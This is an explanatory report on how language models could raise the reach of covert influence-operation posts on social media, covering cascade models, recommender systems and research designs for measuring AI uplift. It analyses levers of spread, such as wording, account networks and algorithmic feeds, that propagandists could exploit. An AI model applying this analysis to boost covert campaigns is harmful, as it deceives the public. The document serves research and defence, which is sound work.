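# AI-Assisted Influence Operations: How Language Models Could Raise the Reach of Social Media Posts, and How That Uplift Is Measured

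## Background on influence operations, reach and uplift

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public debate that hides or misstates who is behind it. Governments, politicians and exile movements run such operations, as do marketing firms that sell the service to clients. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by its covert or deceptive means, regardless of who the sender is or whether the message is true. Some operators try to change people's minds, while others try to rouse people who already agree with them or only want to draw attention away from a story that hurts their sponsor.

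Social media companies police a related category of behaviour. Regardless of content, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for Facebook and Instagram bans coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks in which false identities are central and whose operators try to evade detection or look authentic. An older version also required that a network mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Meta still uses that phrase in a short definition on its security pages, but the current rule has dropped the requirement. The banned category therefore only partly overlaps with influence operations. For example, a ring of fake accounts that sells diet pills can break Meta's rule, though it isn't an influence operation. A radio station that secretly takes its scripts from a foreign government is conducting one, even if it uses no fake accounts.

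In the best-known influence operation of the social media era, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, posed online as ordinary Americans around the 2016 US election, including as Black activists and conservatives. They worked without language models, but an operator today can use one to do much of that writing. A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write new text. Prompting means giving the model a written request, or a few examples, from which it produces its answer.

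### Output, reach, engagement and persuasion

Press coverage of the Russian operation quoted several large numbers that measure different things. Some measure output, which is what the operators post. According to Fortune (2017), they posted about 80,000 pieces of content on Facebook, over 131,000 messages on Twitter and 1,100 YouTube videos.

Reach is the number of people who see a post. The widely remembered figure of 126 million Facebook users overstates reach in this sense. An Associated Press report on Facebook's prepared testimony to Congress, carried by PBS, also said that Facebook had put the posts directly into the feeds of roughly 29 million people. The larger figure adds everyone the posts could have spread to through sharing, and Facebook conceded that many of them may never have seen one, because they had not logged in that day or had scrolled past it.

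Twitter instead reported impressions, 288 million in two and a half months. An impression is a single showing of a post to a user, so the same user can account for thousands. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of 1,496 American survey respondents with their answers. One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts. The researchers estimated that at least 32 million users across the country were potentially exposed over eight months.

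Engagement means the recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, reposts and clicks. Twitter counted 1.4 million direct interactions with the Russian content, about one for every 200 views if the interaction and view counts cover the same posts.

To test whether the operation persuaded people, Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people more than once during the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Two other findings make this less surprising. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed held about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who mostly already backed the candidate the operation favoured, also received about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats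 or independents did. The study covers only Twitter, and it does not show that the operation had no effects. Goldstein and colleagues point to a protest and counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston in 2016, which would not have happened without the agency's Facebook pages. Whether influence operations in general persuade people is still an open question. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but leaves it in doubt whether they change public opinion.

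A message can easily do well on one of the four outcomes and poorly on another, as the following example shows. The case and its numbers are invented. A covert campaign wants a town to vote against a new tram line and tries its message in four ways.

| Version | Posts | People who see it | People who react | People who change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sober post about the cost | 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |
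| The same point as a jibe at the mayor | 1 | 40,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| The sober post, twenty times from one account | 20 | 6,000 | 90 | 20 |
| The jibe, in a closed group of tram opponents | 1 | 500 | 250 | 0 |

The jibe spreads because the mayor's supporters repost it in anger, but they are the people least likely to be convinced by it. Repetition produces twenty times as many posts but loses readers, because bored followers mute the account. More people react to the post in the closed group than to the sober post, even though only a twentieth as many see it, but all of them already opposed the tram.

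Real operations show similar gaps. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis firm Graphika, reports that Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views but very little organic engagement. Where comments did appear, they probably came from fake accounts. Researchers still usually have to work with engagement, because it is public and reach often is not. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate stand-ins for social influence. Clicks and shares are also imperfect stand-ins for reach, as the closed group in the table shows.

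Reach is still worth studying on its own, because a post can't persuade people who never see it, and an operation meant only to distract may need little more than an audience.

### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between the outcome with AI help and the outcome the same actor would have had without it. Suppose a model writes the tram campaign's post and 12,000 people see it, while a post by the campaign's own staff would have reached 10,000. The uplift in reach is 2,000 people, though headlines about "AI-powered" campaigns tend to credit the model with all 12,000.

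Uplift is hard to measure because nobody observes what the actor would have achieved without the model. It would still have written the posts itself, hired a copywriter or pasted the same text everywhere. The Internet Research Agency, for example, used paid staff to post on three platforms. Such an organisation has less to gain in volume from a model than a lone operator who writes badly in the target country's language, so the same tool can give the two very different uplift. Uplift also depends on the outcome chosen, since a model may increase an actor's output tenfold without increasing its reach.

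*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes operations the company shut down. It defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. The definition comes from the chapter on hacking, where the three terms are fairly concrete: intruders finish a breach in hours, attack dozens of victims in parallel and reach further into each victim's systems. The terms have to be adapted for influence operations. Speed would be the time from a news event to the first posts about it, scale the number of posts, accounts and languages, and depth perhaps the care that goes into invented biographies or files on the target audience.

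All of these measure production, and an operation could do well on each of them without having any readers. Anthropic measures reach separately with the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has spread beyond their own accounts. The scale doesn't compare that spread with what the operation would have achieved without AI, so a high rating doesn't show how much the model contributed. An operation can also produce a lot and still rate low on the scale. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic placed it in the second-lowest category.

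### Routes to wider reach

The most direct way a model could raise a post's reach is by improving its wording. People may be more likely to repost something that is clearer, funnier or angrier. Small improvements can add up, since each repost shows the post to a new set of followers. By election day in 2016, reposts from ordinary accounts made up 75–80% of the exposures that Eady and colleagues recorded. Operators who write for a foreign country probably have the most to gain from help with wording, because their own phrasing is clumsy.

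Tailoring text to an audience tries to influence the same decision, one group at a time. A human team can write only a handful of versions of an article, while a model can write one for every combination of age, region and politics. Goldstein and colleagues were uncertain about the benefit, because it depends on how much better a tailored text does than one good text for everybody. They were discussing persuasion, but the same doubt applies to reposts.

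Publishing more posts gives an operation more chances for one to spread widely. It also lets operators test posts on one platform and reuse the successful ones on other platforms. Operators did this before language models existed, but it is easier when text is cheap to produce. However, the posts compete for the attention of the same followers, so reach does not necessarily grow in proportion to output.

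More accounts can make an opinion look popular, and each account brings its own followers, if it has any. Identical text pasted across accounts used to expose these networks, but a model can write different text for each account. Simply counting accounts can mislead, though. In the 2016 data, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in respondents' feeds. *Social Media Influence Operations* (Meier, 2023) notes that creating a fake account and posting model-written text on it is fairly easy, but doesn't guarantee that the text reaches enough of the target audience. For that, the operator needs a network with reach and credibility, which takes a different kind of work.

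A message can also spread beyond the operation's own accounts when a news outlet repeats it. Inside Syria Media Center, a front site of Russian military intelligence, signed articles with the names of invented journalists and placed them in sympathetic publications that did not know the source. The scheme collapsed after the invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor asked questions. A language model can write a new article in seconds, so an operation no longer needs to plagiarise, but it still needs an outlet that will publish the article. This is hardly a problem where a state already owns the outlet. In the cases that Anthropic describes, the widest genuine reach came through state radio and television.

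Chatbots are a newer way for influence operations to reach people. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) reports that language models' answers occasionally link to websites and social media posts belonging to foreign information operations. People can receive these links without following any of the operation's accounts or using social media at all.

### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues set out much of this in January 2023, when the models they examined could write a convincing tweet but tended to lose the thread over long passages. The authors came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, and they drew on a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021. An operator who wants to shape opinion with a language model, they argued, needs four things:

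1. a model that can write realistic text;
2. reliable access to that model;
3. the means to distribute what it writes;
4. an audience that the content can influence.

To reach people, an influence operation needs a way to distribute its posts as well as the ability to write them. Progress in AI directly affects the quality of the text, and cheap or freely downloadable models give operators access to the technology, but neither gives them accounts that people follow.

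Their predictions followed a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which divides operations into actors, behaviour and content. On actors, they expected falling costs to draw in more propagandists of more kinds, and firms for hire to become more prominent. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper versions of known tactics and some new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with one target at a time. They expected content to become more credible and persuasive, and harder to discover because it would no longer be copied and pasted. None of the predictions was about how many people would see the content.

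The case for expecting adoption rested on a simple cost comparison. Let w be the hourly wage, L_h the number of posts a person writes in an hour, L_r the number of model drafts a person can review in an hour, p the share of drafts good enough to use and c the cost of generating one draft. A human team pays w/L_h per post. A team with a model must go through 1/p drafts for each usable one, so it pays (w/L_r + c)/p. When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper if

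L_r / L_h > 1/p

If one draft in five is usable, a reviewer must check more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post for the model to save time. That was a modest requirement in 2023. With current models, the usable share is probably close to one for short posts, so the requirement hardly matters any more. But this calculation covers only the cost of producing posts and doesn't account for readers.

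In November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the forecast had held for speed and scale, but that quality and the ability to reach organic audiences had stayed low in the operations they reviewed. They cite other researchers' proposal to add a "D", for distribution, to the scheme of actors, behaviour and content. Anthropic likewise found in 2026 that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no authentic engagement. That finding calls for caution because a model developer often sees an operation while its staff are still building it, and Anthropic cut several off before they could gather an audience.

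## How a post spreads through a follower network

An influence operation's own followers see its posts first. On a platform that delivers posts only along follower links, other users see a post only if someone they follow reposts it. The follower network is the set of these links. A cascade is the chain of reposts that starts from one post. The repost probability is the chance that a user who sees the post reposts it. An operator who asks a language model for better wording is mostly trying to raise that probability.

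### The independent cascade model

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, asked which customers a company should win over first if it wants word of mouth to do the rest. For that they needed a model of how something passes from person to person. The simplest one they considered was the independent cascade model, which marketing researchers had already used. Applied to reposts, it works like this:

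1. One user publishes a post.
2. Each of that user's followers has one chance to repost it. The probability can differ from one pair of users to the next, but it doesn't depend on what has happened so far.
3. Each follower who reposts gives their own followers one chance in the next round, except those who have already reposted.
4. The process stops when a round brings no new reposts.

A follower who ignores the post can still repost it later if someone else they follow shares it, but the first sharer has only one chance to prompt a repost from that follower.

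The outcome of a single run depends largely on chance, so researchers run the simulation many times and average the number of sharers. Kempe and colleagues ran it 10,000 times for each set of starting users and found the average about as accurate as after 300,000 runs. They also showed that the timing of the chance events doesn't matter, so one can flip a weighted coin for every link beforehand and keep only the links where the coin succeeds. The sharers are then everyone connected to the starting user by an unbroken chain of kept links.

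In the linear threshold model, exposures add up. Each user has a random threshold between 0 and 1 and gives a weight to every account they follow, with the weights summing to at most 1. The user reposts once the combined weight of the accounts that have shared the post reaches the threshold. For example, a user who follows five accounts, each with a weight of 0.2, and has a threshold of 0.5 reposts only after three of them have shared the post. In the independent cascade model, one share could be enough.

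Research on AI-written posts has used the independent cascade model. For example, *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a spread estimator, which learns repost probabilities from past reposts and predicts how far a new post would travel.

### What a higher repost probability is worth

A full simulation needs a map of the whole network, but a rough answer needs only two numbers. Suppose that every sharer has k followers and that each of them reposts with probability p. On average, each sharer then triggers

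R = kp

further sharers. The starting user triggers R people, they trigger R² more between them, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected number of sharers, including the starting user, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some posts still die out early, but one that catches on keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach.

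If each sharer has 100 followers and 0.8% of them repost, R is 0.8 and the expected size is 5. If a language model improves the wording and raises the repost rate p by a tenth, to 0.88%, R becomes 0.88 and the expected size rises to 8.3, a gain of 67%. If only 0.3% of followers had reposted originally, R would have been 0.3, and the same 10% rise in p would have increased the expected size by only about 4.5%.

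| R before | Expected sharers | Expected sharers after a 10% rise in p | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 900% |

The effect of better wording on reach therefore depends on how close R is to 1, the point at which spread becomes self-sustaining. Even if an experiment shows that a model's rewrites raise the repost probability by 10%, researchers can't calculate the effect on reach without knowing R.

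The same factor applies to impressions. If the starting account has f followers, its post makes f impressions directly and f/(1 − R) in total, including those from reposts. When R is 0.3, the improved wording increases impressions by 4.5%, while posting the old wording from an account with ten times as many followers increases them by 900%.

Kempe and colleagues give a less artificial example of the jump near R = 1. They simulated cascades on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. When each joint paper gave a physicist a 1% chance of triggering a coauthor, each starting physicist triggered about three others on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen starter triggered almost a quarter of the network.

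### Where the approximation fails

People who follow each other tend to follow the same accounts. If two sharers each have 100 followers, and 50 people follow both, the two reach 150 people, not 200. In the independent cascade model, this overlap reduces reach but hardly changes the number of sharers when p is small, because people who follow both sharers get two chances to repost.

That second showing may not have the same effect as the first. Somebody who ignored a joke once will probably ignore it again, but a second repost of a piece of news may make it look important. Kempe and colleagues allow for both possibilities in a more general version of their model, where the probability depends on who has already tried. Saturation also occurs across a whole network. In their simulation at a 10% probability, the first starter had already triggered so many physicists that adding more central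 physicists as starters reached almost nobody new.

The formula also leaves out time. According to the survey *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), most reactions to a post come soon after it appears and don't last long, so people several steps down the chain get an old post. If R starts at 0.8 but halves with every round, the expected size is 2.2 instead of 5, and a 10% rise in p adds about 8% instead of 67%. The large gains in the table depend on long chains, so fading attention removes most of them.

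Unequal follower counts work in the other direction. The physicists had about ten co-authors each on average, so at 1% the formula gives an R of roughly 0.1 and an expected size of 1.1. The simulated cascades were several times larger, probably in the main because the chosen starters had far more co-authors than average. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, give the general result for random networks. Self-sustaining spread becomes possible not at R = 1 but at

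R = 1/(1 + (σ/k)²)

where k is now the average number of connections and σ their standard deviation. If σ is three times the average, the threshold falls to 0.1. A post that would otherwise die out can continue because it is seldom many steps away from somebody with an enormous following. This assumes that well-connected people are also more likely to receive the post, which is less certain on a platform where a celebrity with ten million followers may follow only fifty accounts.

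### What real cascades look like

Most posts are never passed on. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced seven things that people pass on online, from news links on Twitter to a paid phone service. Between 73% and 96% of the users who started with an item led nobody else to take it up. The figure was 95% for news stories on Twitter and 96% for YouTube videos posted there. The average cascade had between 1.1 and 1.4 members, including the starter, and in every domain fewer than 4% of cascades went further than one step.

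That alone would not rule out an important role for viral spread, because a few large cascades could still account for most of the people who took part. Most jumps of bird flu to humans infect only a handful of people, for example, but a single pandemic can account for nearly all the cases there have ever been. Goel, Watts and Goldstein found no such pattern in online cascades, where those with more than ten members held less than 10% of all participants.

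The earlier analysis might have missed very rare events, so Goel and colleagues repeated it with about a billion cascades of links posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 sharers. About 99% of the sharers were either starting users or their direct followers, and one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 sharers.

An average size of 1.3 corresponds to an R of about 0.23. At that value, a 10% rise in the repost probability adds about 3% to the number of sharers, and doubling the probability adds only 43%. If anything, the formula overstates these gains. It predicts that about 5% of sharers will be more than one step from the start, but in the data the share is about 1%, so reposts triggered fewer further reposts than the original posts did.

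Cascades on other platforms and topics look similar. On Gab, a lightly moderated network, *Spread of hate speech in online social media* (2018) found an average cascade size of 1.27 for posts by users it classed as hateful and 1.22 for posts by others. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) covers the Irish abortion referendum, a topic closer to the usual subjects of influence operations. It found a median cascade depth of one step and a mean of 1.89.

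The rare large cascades are mostly broadcasts, in which most sharers repost directly from one account with a huge following. Goel and colleagues measured this by the average number of steps between any two sharers in a cascade. The average is about 2 for a pure broadcast, since any two followers are connected through the same account, and it rises when a post is reshared along longer chains. Among pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was still below 3. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports medians of about 2 on the Chinese platform Weibo, with a slight fall for posts with more than 3,000 reposts, which it attributes to promotion by celebrities and organisations.

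Petitions are an exception that matters for political campaigns. Their median was between 7 and 8, roughly what a branching tree three or four generations deep would produce. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions have fewer large accounts to broadcast them and so have to spread from person to person. A covert campaign that no celebrity will share may also have to spread this way, in which case it would have more to gain from wording than the averages suggest.

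The Russian operation of 2016 also seems to have had a much higher R than the average link. In Eady and colleagues' data, reposts accounted for 75–80% of its exposures by election day. In the simple formula, the share of impressions that comes through reposts equals R, so R would be 0.75 to 0.8, and a 10% rise in the repost probability would have increased the operation's impressions by 43–67%. But a single round of reposts by accounts with large followings could produce the same share, and the gain would then have been only about 8%. We can't tell from the share alone which happened, but most large cascades are flat, so the lower figure is the better guess.

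How far a post travelled is also poor evidence of how good it was. Goel and colleagues simulated equally catchy posts on a network of 25 million users with very unequal numbers of connections. The simulation still reproduced many features of the real data, although its cascades were less varied in shape. However, *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), a study of Facebook, suggests that an item's appeal may matter more in the long run than the shape of its early spread. Among posts that ordinary users started, those whose first three reshares all came directly from the original tended to grow largest, even though they grew slowly.

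Goel, Watts and Goldstein recommend that marketers stop trying to create "social epidemics" and instead try to get slightly more spread from each starting user, where they expect small improvements in pass-along rates to be worthwhile. This is sensible advice for anyone who publishes thousands of posts, including influence operations, but the expected gain is only a few per cent per post.

### What recommender systems change

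The Twitter data come from 2011 and 2012, when a post mostly had to travel along follower links. On today's platforms, a recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. On Facebook's main feed in the United States, recommended posts from sources the viewer had no connection to made up 39.0% of views in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Their share was 10.7% in the last quarter of 2021, as The Cryptonomist reported from an earlier edition. Posts from friends and family made up 57% of views in Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), while posts from friends now make up 20.2%.

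The figures leave out advertising and anything people watch outside the main feed. When a view fits more than one category, Meta counts it under the first that applies, starting with recommendations. Neither the exclusions nor this counting rule is likely to explain a more than threefold rise. The older research also needs to be read with care because it followed links to news sites, videos and petitions, and the report found that only 1.1% of views on Facebook now go to posts with a link to an outside site.

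The newest detailed account of how such a system ranks posts comes from X (2026), formerly Twitter, which updated it on 15 May 2026. X's "For You" feed gathers recent posts from the accounts a user follows, along with posts from the whole platform that match what the user has reacted to before. A model based on Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting and blocking the author. The score of a post is

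score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

and the feed shows the posts with the highest scores, after some adjustments. One of these lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly, which limits what an operation can gain by flooding the feed from one account. Another changes the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. X gives no share of views for such posts, so Facebook's figure is the best official guide to their importance.

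A post can reach strangers without a single repost if the ranking model predicts that they will react to it. This helps an operation that writes well but has few followers, the case in which the follower model predicts the least reach. However, predicted blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so when a post angers people into reposting it, these reactions may cancel the gain from the reposts.

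Early engagement can also affect a post's later reach. The May 2026 version of X's system fetches the engagement counts of candidate posts, though X doesn't explain how much they matter. PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, interprets the new code as responding to engagement immediately, whereas under the old system a post could gain momentum hours after publication. If that is right, the first few reactions matter more than they used to.

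The simple formula shows why recommending posts to strangers could make good wording more valuable. In the earlier example, each sharer had 100 followers and the repost probability was 0.3%, which gave an R of 0.3. If a recommender system also shows every repost to 100 strangers who are just as likely to pass it on, R doubles to 0.6. A 10% rise in the repost probability then adds 18% to the number of sharers instead of 4.5%. If the system also responds to the stronger reaction by showing each repost to 10% more strangers, the gain is 30%. These numbers are invented, and strangers are probably less willing than followers to repost. But a network where spread was far from self-sustaining in 2012 may be closer to it now, at least for posts that the system ranks highly.

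There is little direct evidence of how much each channel contributes to a post's spread. In *MIDSim*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to try to reproduce how news of a leak at an AI conference had spread. On Twitter and on RedNote, a Chinese platform, a version with only recommendations and search came closer to the real totals than a version with only follower links and notifications. On Weibo, the version with follower links and notifications came closer. The Twitter data contained 44 posts and the Weibo data 23, all about the same event, which is too little data to rank the platforms.

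## Ways to estimate uplift, and their errors

To write uplift as a formula, let Y₁ be a post's reach with AI help and Y₀ its reach without. The uplift is

U = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

where E means the average over all the luck in a post's spread. The author, the message and the moment have to be the same on both sides. Otherwise the comparison also picks up the effect of a bigger following, a catchier subject or a quieter news day. Researchers often give the result as a percentage, E[Y₁]/E[Y₀] − 1, and many count reposts instead of reach.

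Estimated uplift depends on what the AI-written post is compared with. Suppose an operator's own draft would get 100 reposts on average, a skilled editor's version 112, an older model's version 113 and the newest model's version 115. With these invented numbers, the newest model's uplift is 15% over the draft, 2.7% over the editor's version and 1.8% over the older model's. The draft is the right comparison for a lone operator who would otherwise post it unedited, while the editor's version is fairer for an agency with paid writers. A developer who wants to know whether a new model adds to the danger should compare it with the older model, since operators already have that one. Zhao and colleagues compared their rewrites with the original posts, which tends to give the largest figure.

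### Five designs

| Design | What researchers randomise | What they measure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread estimator | Only the simulated repost decisions | Predicted number of sharers | The estimator may misjudge new wording |
| Comparison of existing posts | Nothing | Real reposts | The posts differ in more than the use of AI |
| Simulated users | Which post or feed each simulated user gets | Likes and reposts by language models | Language models may not react as people do |
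| Survey | Which version each respondent reads | Stated willingness to share | People say one thing and do another |
| Live test | Which version an account posts, or which users get which version | Real impressions, clicks and reposts | Versions compete, and the platform chooses who sees them |

Zhao and colleagues trained their spread estimator on posts from Weibo. It represents the author, the reader and the text as lists of numbers and combines them into a probability that the reader will repost the text. For each past post, the training data contain the users who reposted it and two randomly chosen followers who did not. A simulation with the independent cascade model then converts the probabilities into an expected number of sharers.

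Using only two non-reposters per post saves computing time, but it makes reposting look far more common than it is. Unless somebody rescales the probabilities, the simulated cascades will be too large. The original posts reached 122 simulated sharers on average, while the average Twitter cascade in Goel and colleagues' data had 1.3. The Weibo posts may have been unusually popular, but the gap is a reason not to take the percentages literally. The gain from better wording depends heavily on how easily posts spread.

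Zhao and colleagues tested the estimator on past posts, and it identified the real reposters better than simpler rules, such as giving every link the same probability. They never published a rewritten post. An estimator can pass a test on past posts by learning which authors and topics are popular, but it must distinguish between two wordings of the same post to measure uplift.

People find it much harder to predict which of two tweets will get more retweets when both have the same author and topic. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compared pairs of existing tweets in which the same user had posted the same link in different words. People who saw both versions picked the one with more retweets 61.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment with tweets by different authors on different topics, two people picked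 correctly 74–81% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much retweet counts vary for reasons other than wording, using 632,000 pairs of tweets with identical text. If the author had more than 5,000 followers and the second tweet followed within 12 hours, the correlation between the two counts was 0.853. For all other pairs it was 0.305, so when the researchers compared tweets with different wording, they kept only pairs that met both conditions. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept the pairs whose retweet counts differed most, 5% at each end of the distribution, for a final set of 11,404. The set is good for finding out which wording gets more retweets, but it can't show how much wording matters on average, because it leaves out the pairs whose counts differed little.

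Most comparisons of existing posts can't hold the author and link fixed, so researchers compare similar posts instead. *Attentional DoS* (2026) tests whether posts on X spread further when the same accounts repost them repeatedly. It uses about 614,000 cascades with repeats and 235,000 without. Most of the cascades with repeats couldn't be matched to one without repeats in the same state, so the comparison covers only a minority of them. In that minority, later growth depended on how many people usually react to the repeating account, not on the number of repeats. A cruder comparison could have mistaken the effect of a large audience for an effect of repetition.

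Existing data also seldom show how a user came across a post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses the standard guess, which attributes a user's repost to the followed account that had shared the post most recently. This guess misses posts that arrive through recommendations, and the data omit deleted reposts.

A survey avoids these problems by randomising which version people read, but it measures what people say they would do, not what they do. Respondents also pay more attention than they would in a feed. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 X users and asked each to consider an advertisement for ten seconds before deciding whether to click, which few people would do while scrolling. A survey also records only the first reader's response, so any estimate of reach needs a model of later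 reposts.

The survey followed a live test of the same advertisements. Kurek and colleagues randomly divided followers of five accounts that had spread health misinformation into four groups. Each group received a different advertisement suggesting a more reliable account to follow. When the advertisement promoted the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), persuasive wording drew clicks on 1.56% of impressions and neutral wording on 0.94%. For a little-known team of science writers, the figures were 0.80% and 0.83%. The persuasive versions also had a different picture, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but whatever raised the CDC's click rate did not raise the science writers'. Because the effect can depend on the sender, the formula for uplift has to hold the author fixed.

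With advertisements, researchers can also buy the same number of impressions for every version. This matched exposure design isolates how people react once they see a post. It doesn't measure any effect the wording has on how many people the recommender system shows the post to, and that effect may be a large part of the uplift in reach. A platform can go further and randomise the writing tool itself, as Meta did with Facebook advertisers.

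### How well simulated users match people

Simulated users are cheap, and they let researchers change one variable at a time. But a language model's decisions about what to repost may differ from a person's. Several studies from 2026 tested some aspects of how closely the two match.

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, asked whether simulated users respond to their surroundings as theories of human attention predict. They created 558 simulated users from real Weibo profiles and showed them feeds of about 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts. Under neutral instructions, the odds of a reaction were 73% lower with the longest feed than with the shortest. Posts that already had likes and reposts attracted more of them. Both results agree with theory, but the study did not compare them with human data.

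Peng and colleagues also varied what the instructions described as normal behaviour. Without any such description, reposts made up less than 0.2% of the simulated users' actions. When the instructions described reposting as the usual reaction, the share rose to between 1.6% and 5.5%. A small change in the instructions can change the repost rate at least eightfold, while the difference between two post wordings may be only 15%. Comparing the wordings could still be sound if the instructions raised the repost rate for both in the same proportion, but the study didn't test that.

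Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether the behaviour of one simulated user predicts a whole cascade. They used four short political posts. They first asked single simulated users, yes or no, whether they would share a post, telling them only how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of accounts followed and accounts sharing. They then put the same question to simulated users in networks of 1,000, running each setting 100 times.

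The single-user answers predicted the cascades well, as long as the researchers recorded how many accounts each simulated user followed. When 2 of 10 followed accounts had shared a post, the simulated user shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based only on the fraction of followed accounts that had shared the post, which is the same in both cases, were often badly wrong.

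Baumann and Starnini's study validates forecasts about groups of language models that are based on tests of individual ones. They say the agreement is to be expected, because their simulated users have no memory and base each decision only on what the question contains. The study doesn't test whether people behave the same way, and the repost rates suggest that they don't. A simulated user who followed three accounts, one of which had shared a post about gun rights, shared the post 82% of the time. In Goel and colleagues' Twitter data, the average link got about 0.3 reposts from all its readers combined.

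*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated cascades with the real cascades of three hateful posts and one harmless post on Bluesky, an open social network. Each post had between 2,200 and 4,000 reposters. Huang simulated the spread along the follower links between these reposters, using several kinds of model, including simulated users with individual profiles.

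None of the models could reproduce the size of the hateful cascades. Even if every user reposted whatever they saw, the hateful posts would have reached only 8–24% of their real reposters, because most reposters had no chain of follower links to the author. The figure was 87% for the harmless post. Huang thinks the hateful posts spread largely through algorithmic feeds. If so, a spread estimator that uses only the follower network, like Zhao and colleagues', would miss most of these cascades.

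Huang therefore compared features that don't depend on size. For the average number of steps between sharers, a single language model without individual profiles had the lowest error, at 0.57, compared with 0.73 for simulated users with profiles and about 1.06 for rules that ignore the text. The share of hostile reposters also matched closely, but this is weak evidence because at least 97% of the people in each simulated network were already hostile. The networks contained nobody who had seen the post and ignored it, so they can't be used to check whether the simulated repost probability is right. When Huang added three more hateful cascades, each of the main findings about the real data held in only three of the six cascades.

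Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared simulated users with a field experiment. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets and replaced two or four tweets with news from reliable outlets. The field experiment had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. To compare the two, Li and colleagues divided the rise in news's share of activity by the rise in its share of the feed:

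| | Rise in share of feed (points) | Rise in share of activity (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Simulation, two news posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four news posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

Users who picked posts at random would produce a ratio of 1, so the ratios are less close than they look. The simulation had to reproduce only the increase from 1 to 1.36, and with four news posts it reproduced less than a third of that increase. The ratios also measure different activities, since the YouTube experiment counted videos watched and the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

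Li and colleagues have no human benchmark for their largest effect, which came from moving news to the top of the feed. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of reactions went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give more weight to the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of this effect.

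None of these studies tests whether two wordings of the same post differ by the same percentage among simulated users as among people, which is what an estimate of uplift needs most. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025) compares predictions with what real users did, but its models choose only between retweeting, quoting and rewriting a trending post. They can't ignore it, which is what nearly everybody does. *IO Factory* (2026) compares whole simulated campaigns with matched baselines, and it too doesn't claim to estimate real-world persuasion. The four 2026 studies described first mostly used small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B, so newer models might do better. Until a study directly compares simulated users with people in this way, simulated users are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating uplift.

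### How many posts a test needs

Repost counts are so uneven that a few posts can decide the result of an experiment. If the logarithm of reposts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the top 1% of posts collect about 20% of all reposts, and the average is three times the median. An arm of the experiment that happens to contain two or three more of these top posts will look better whatever the wording.

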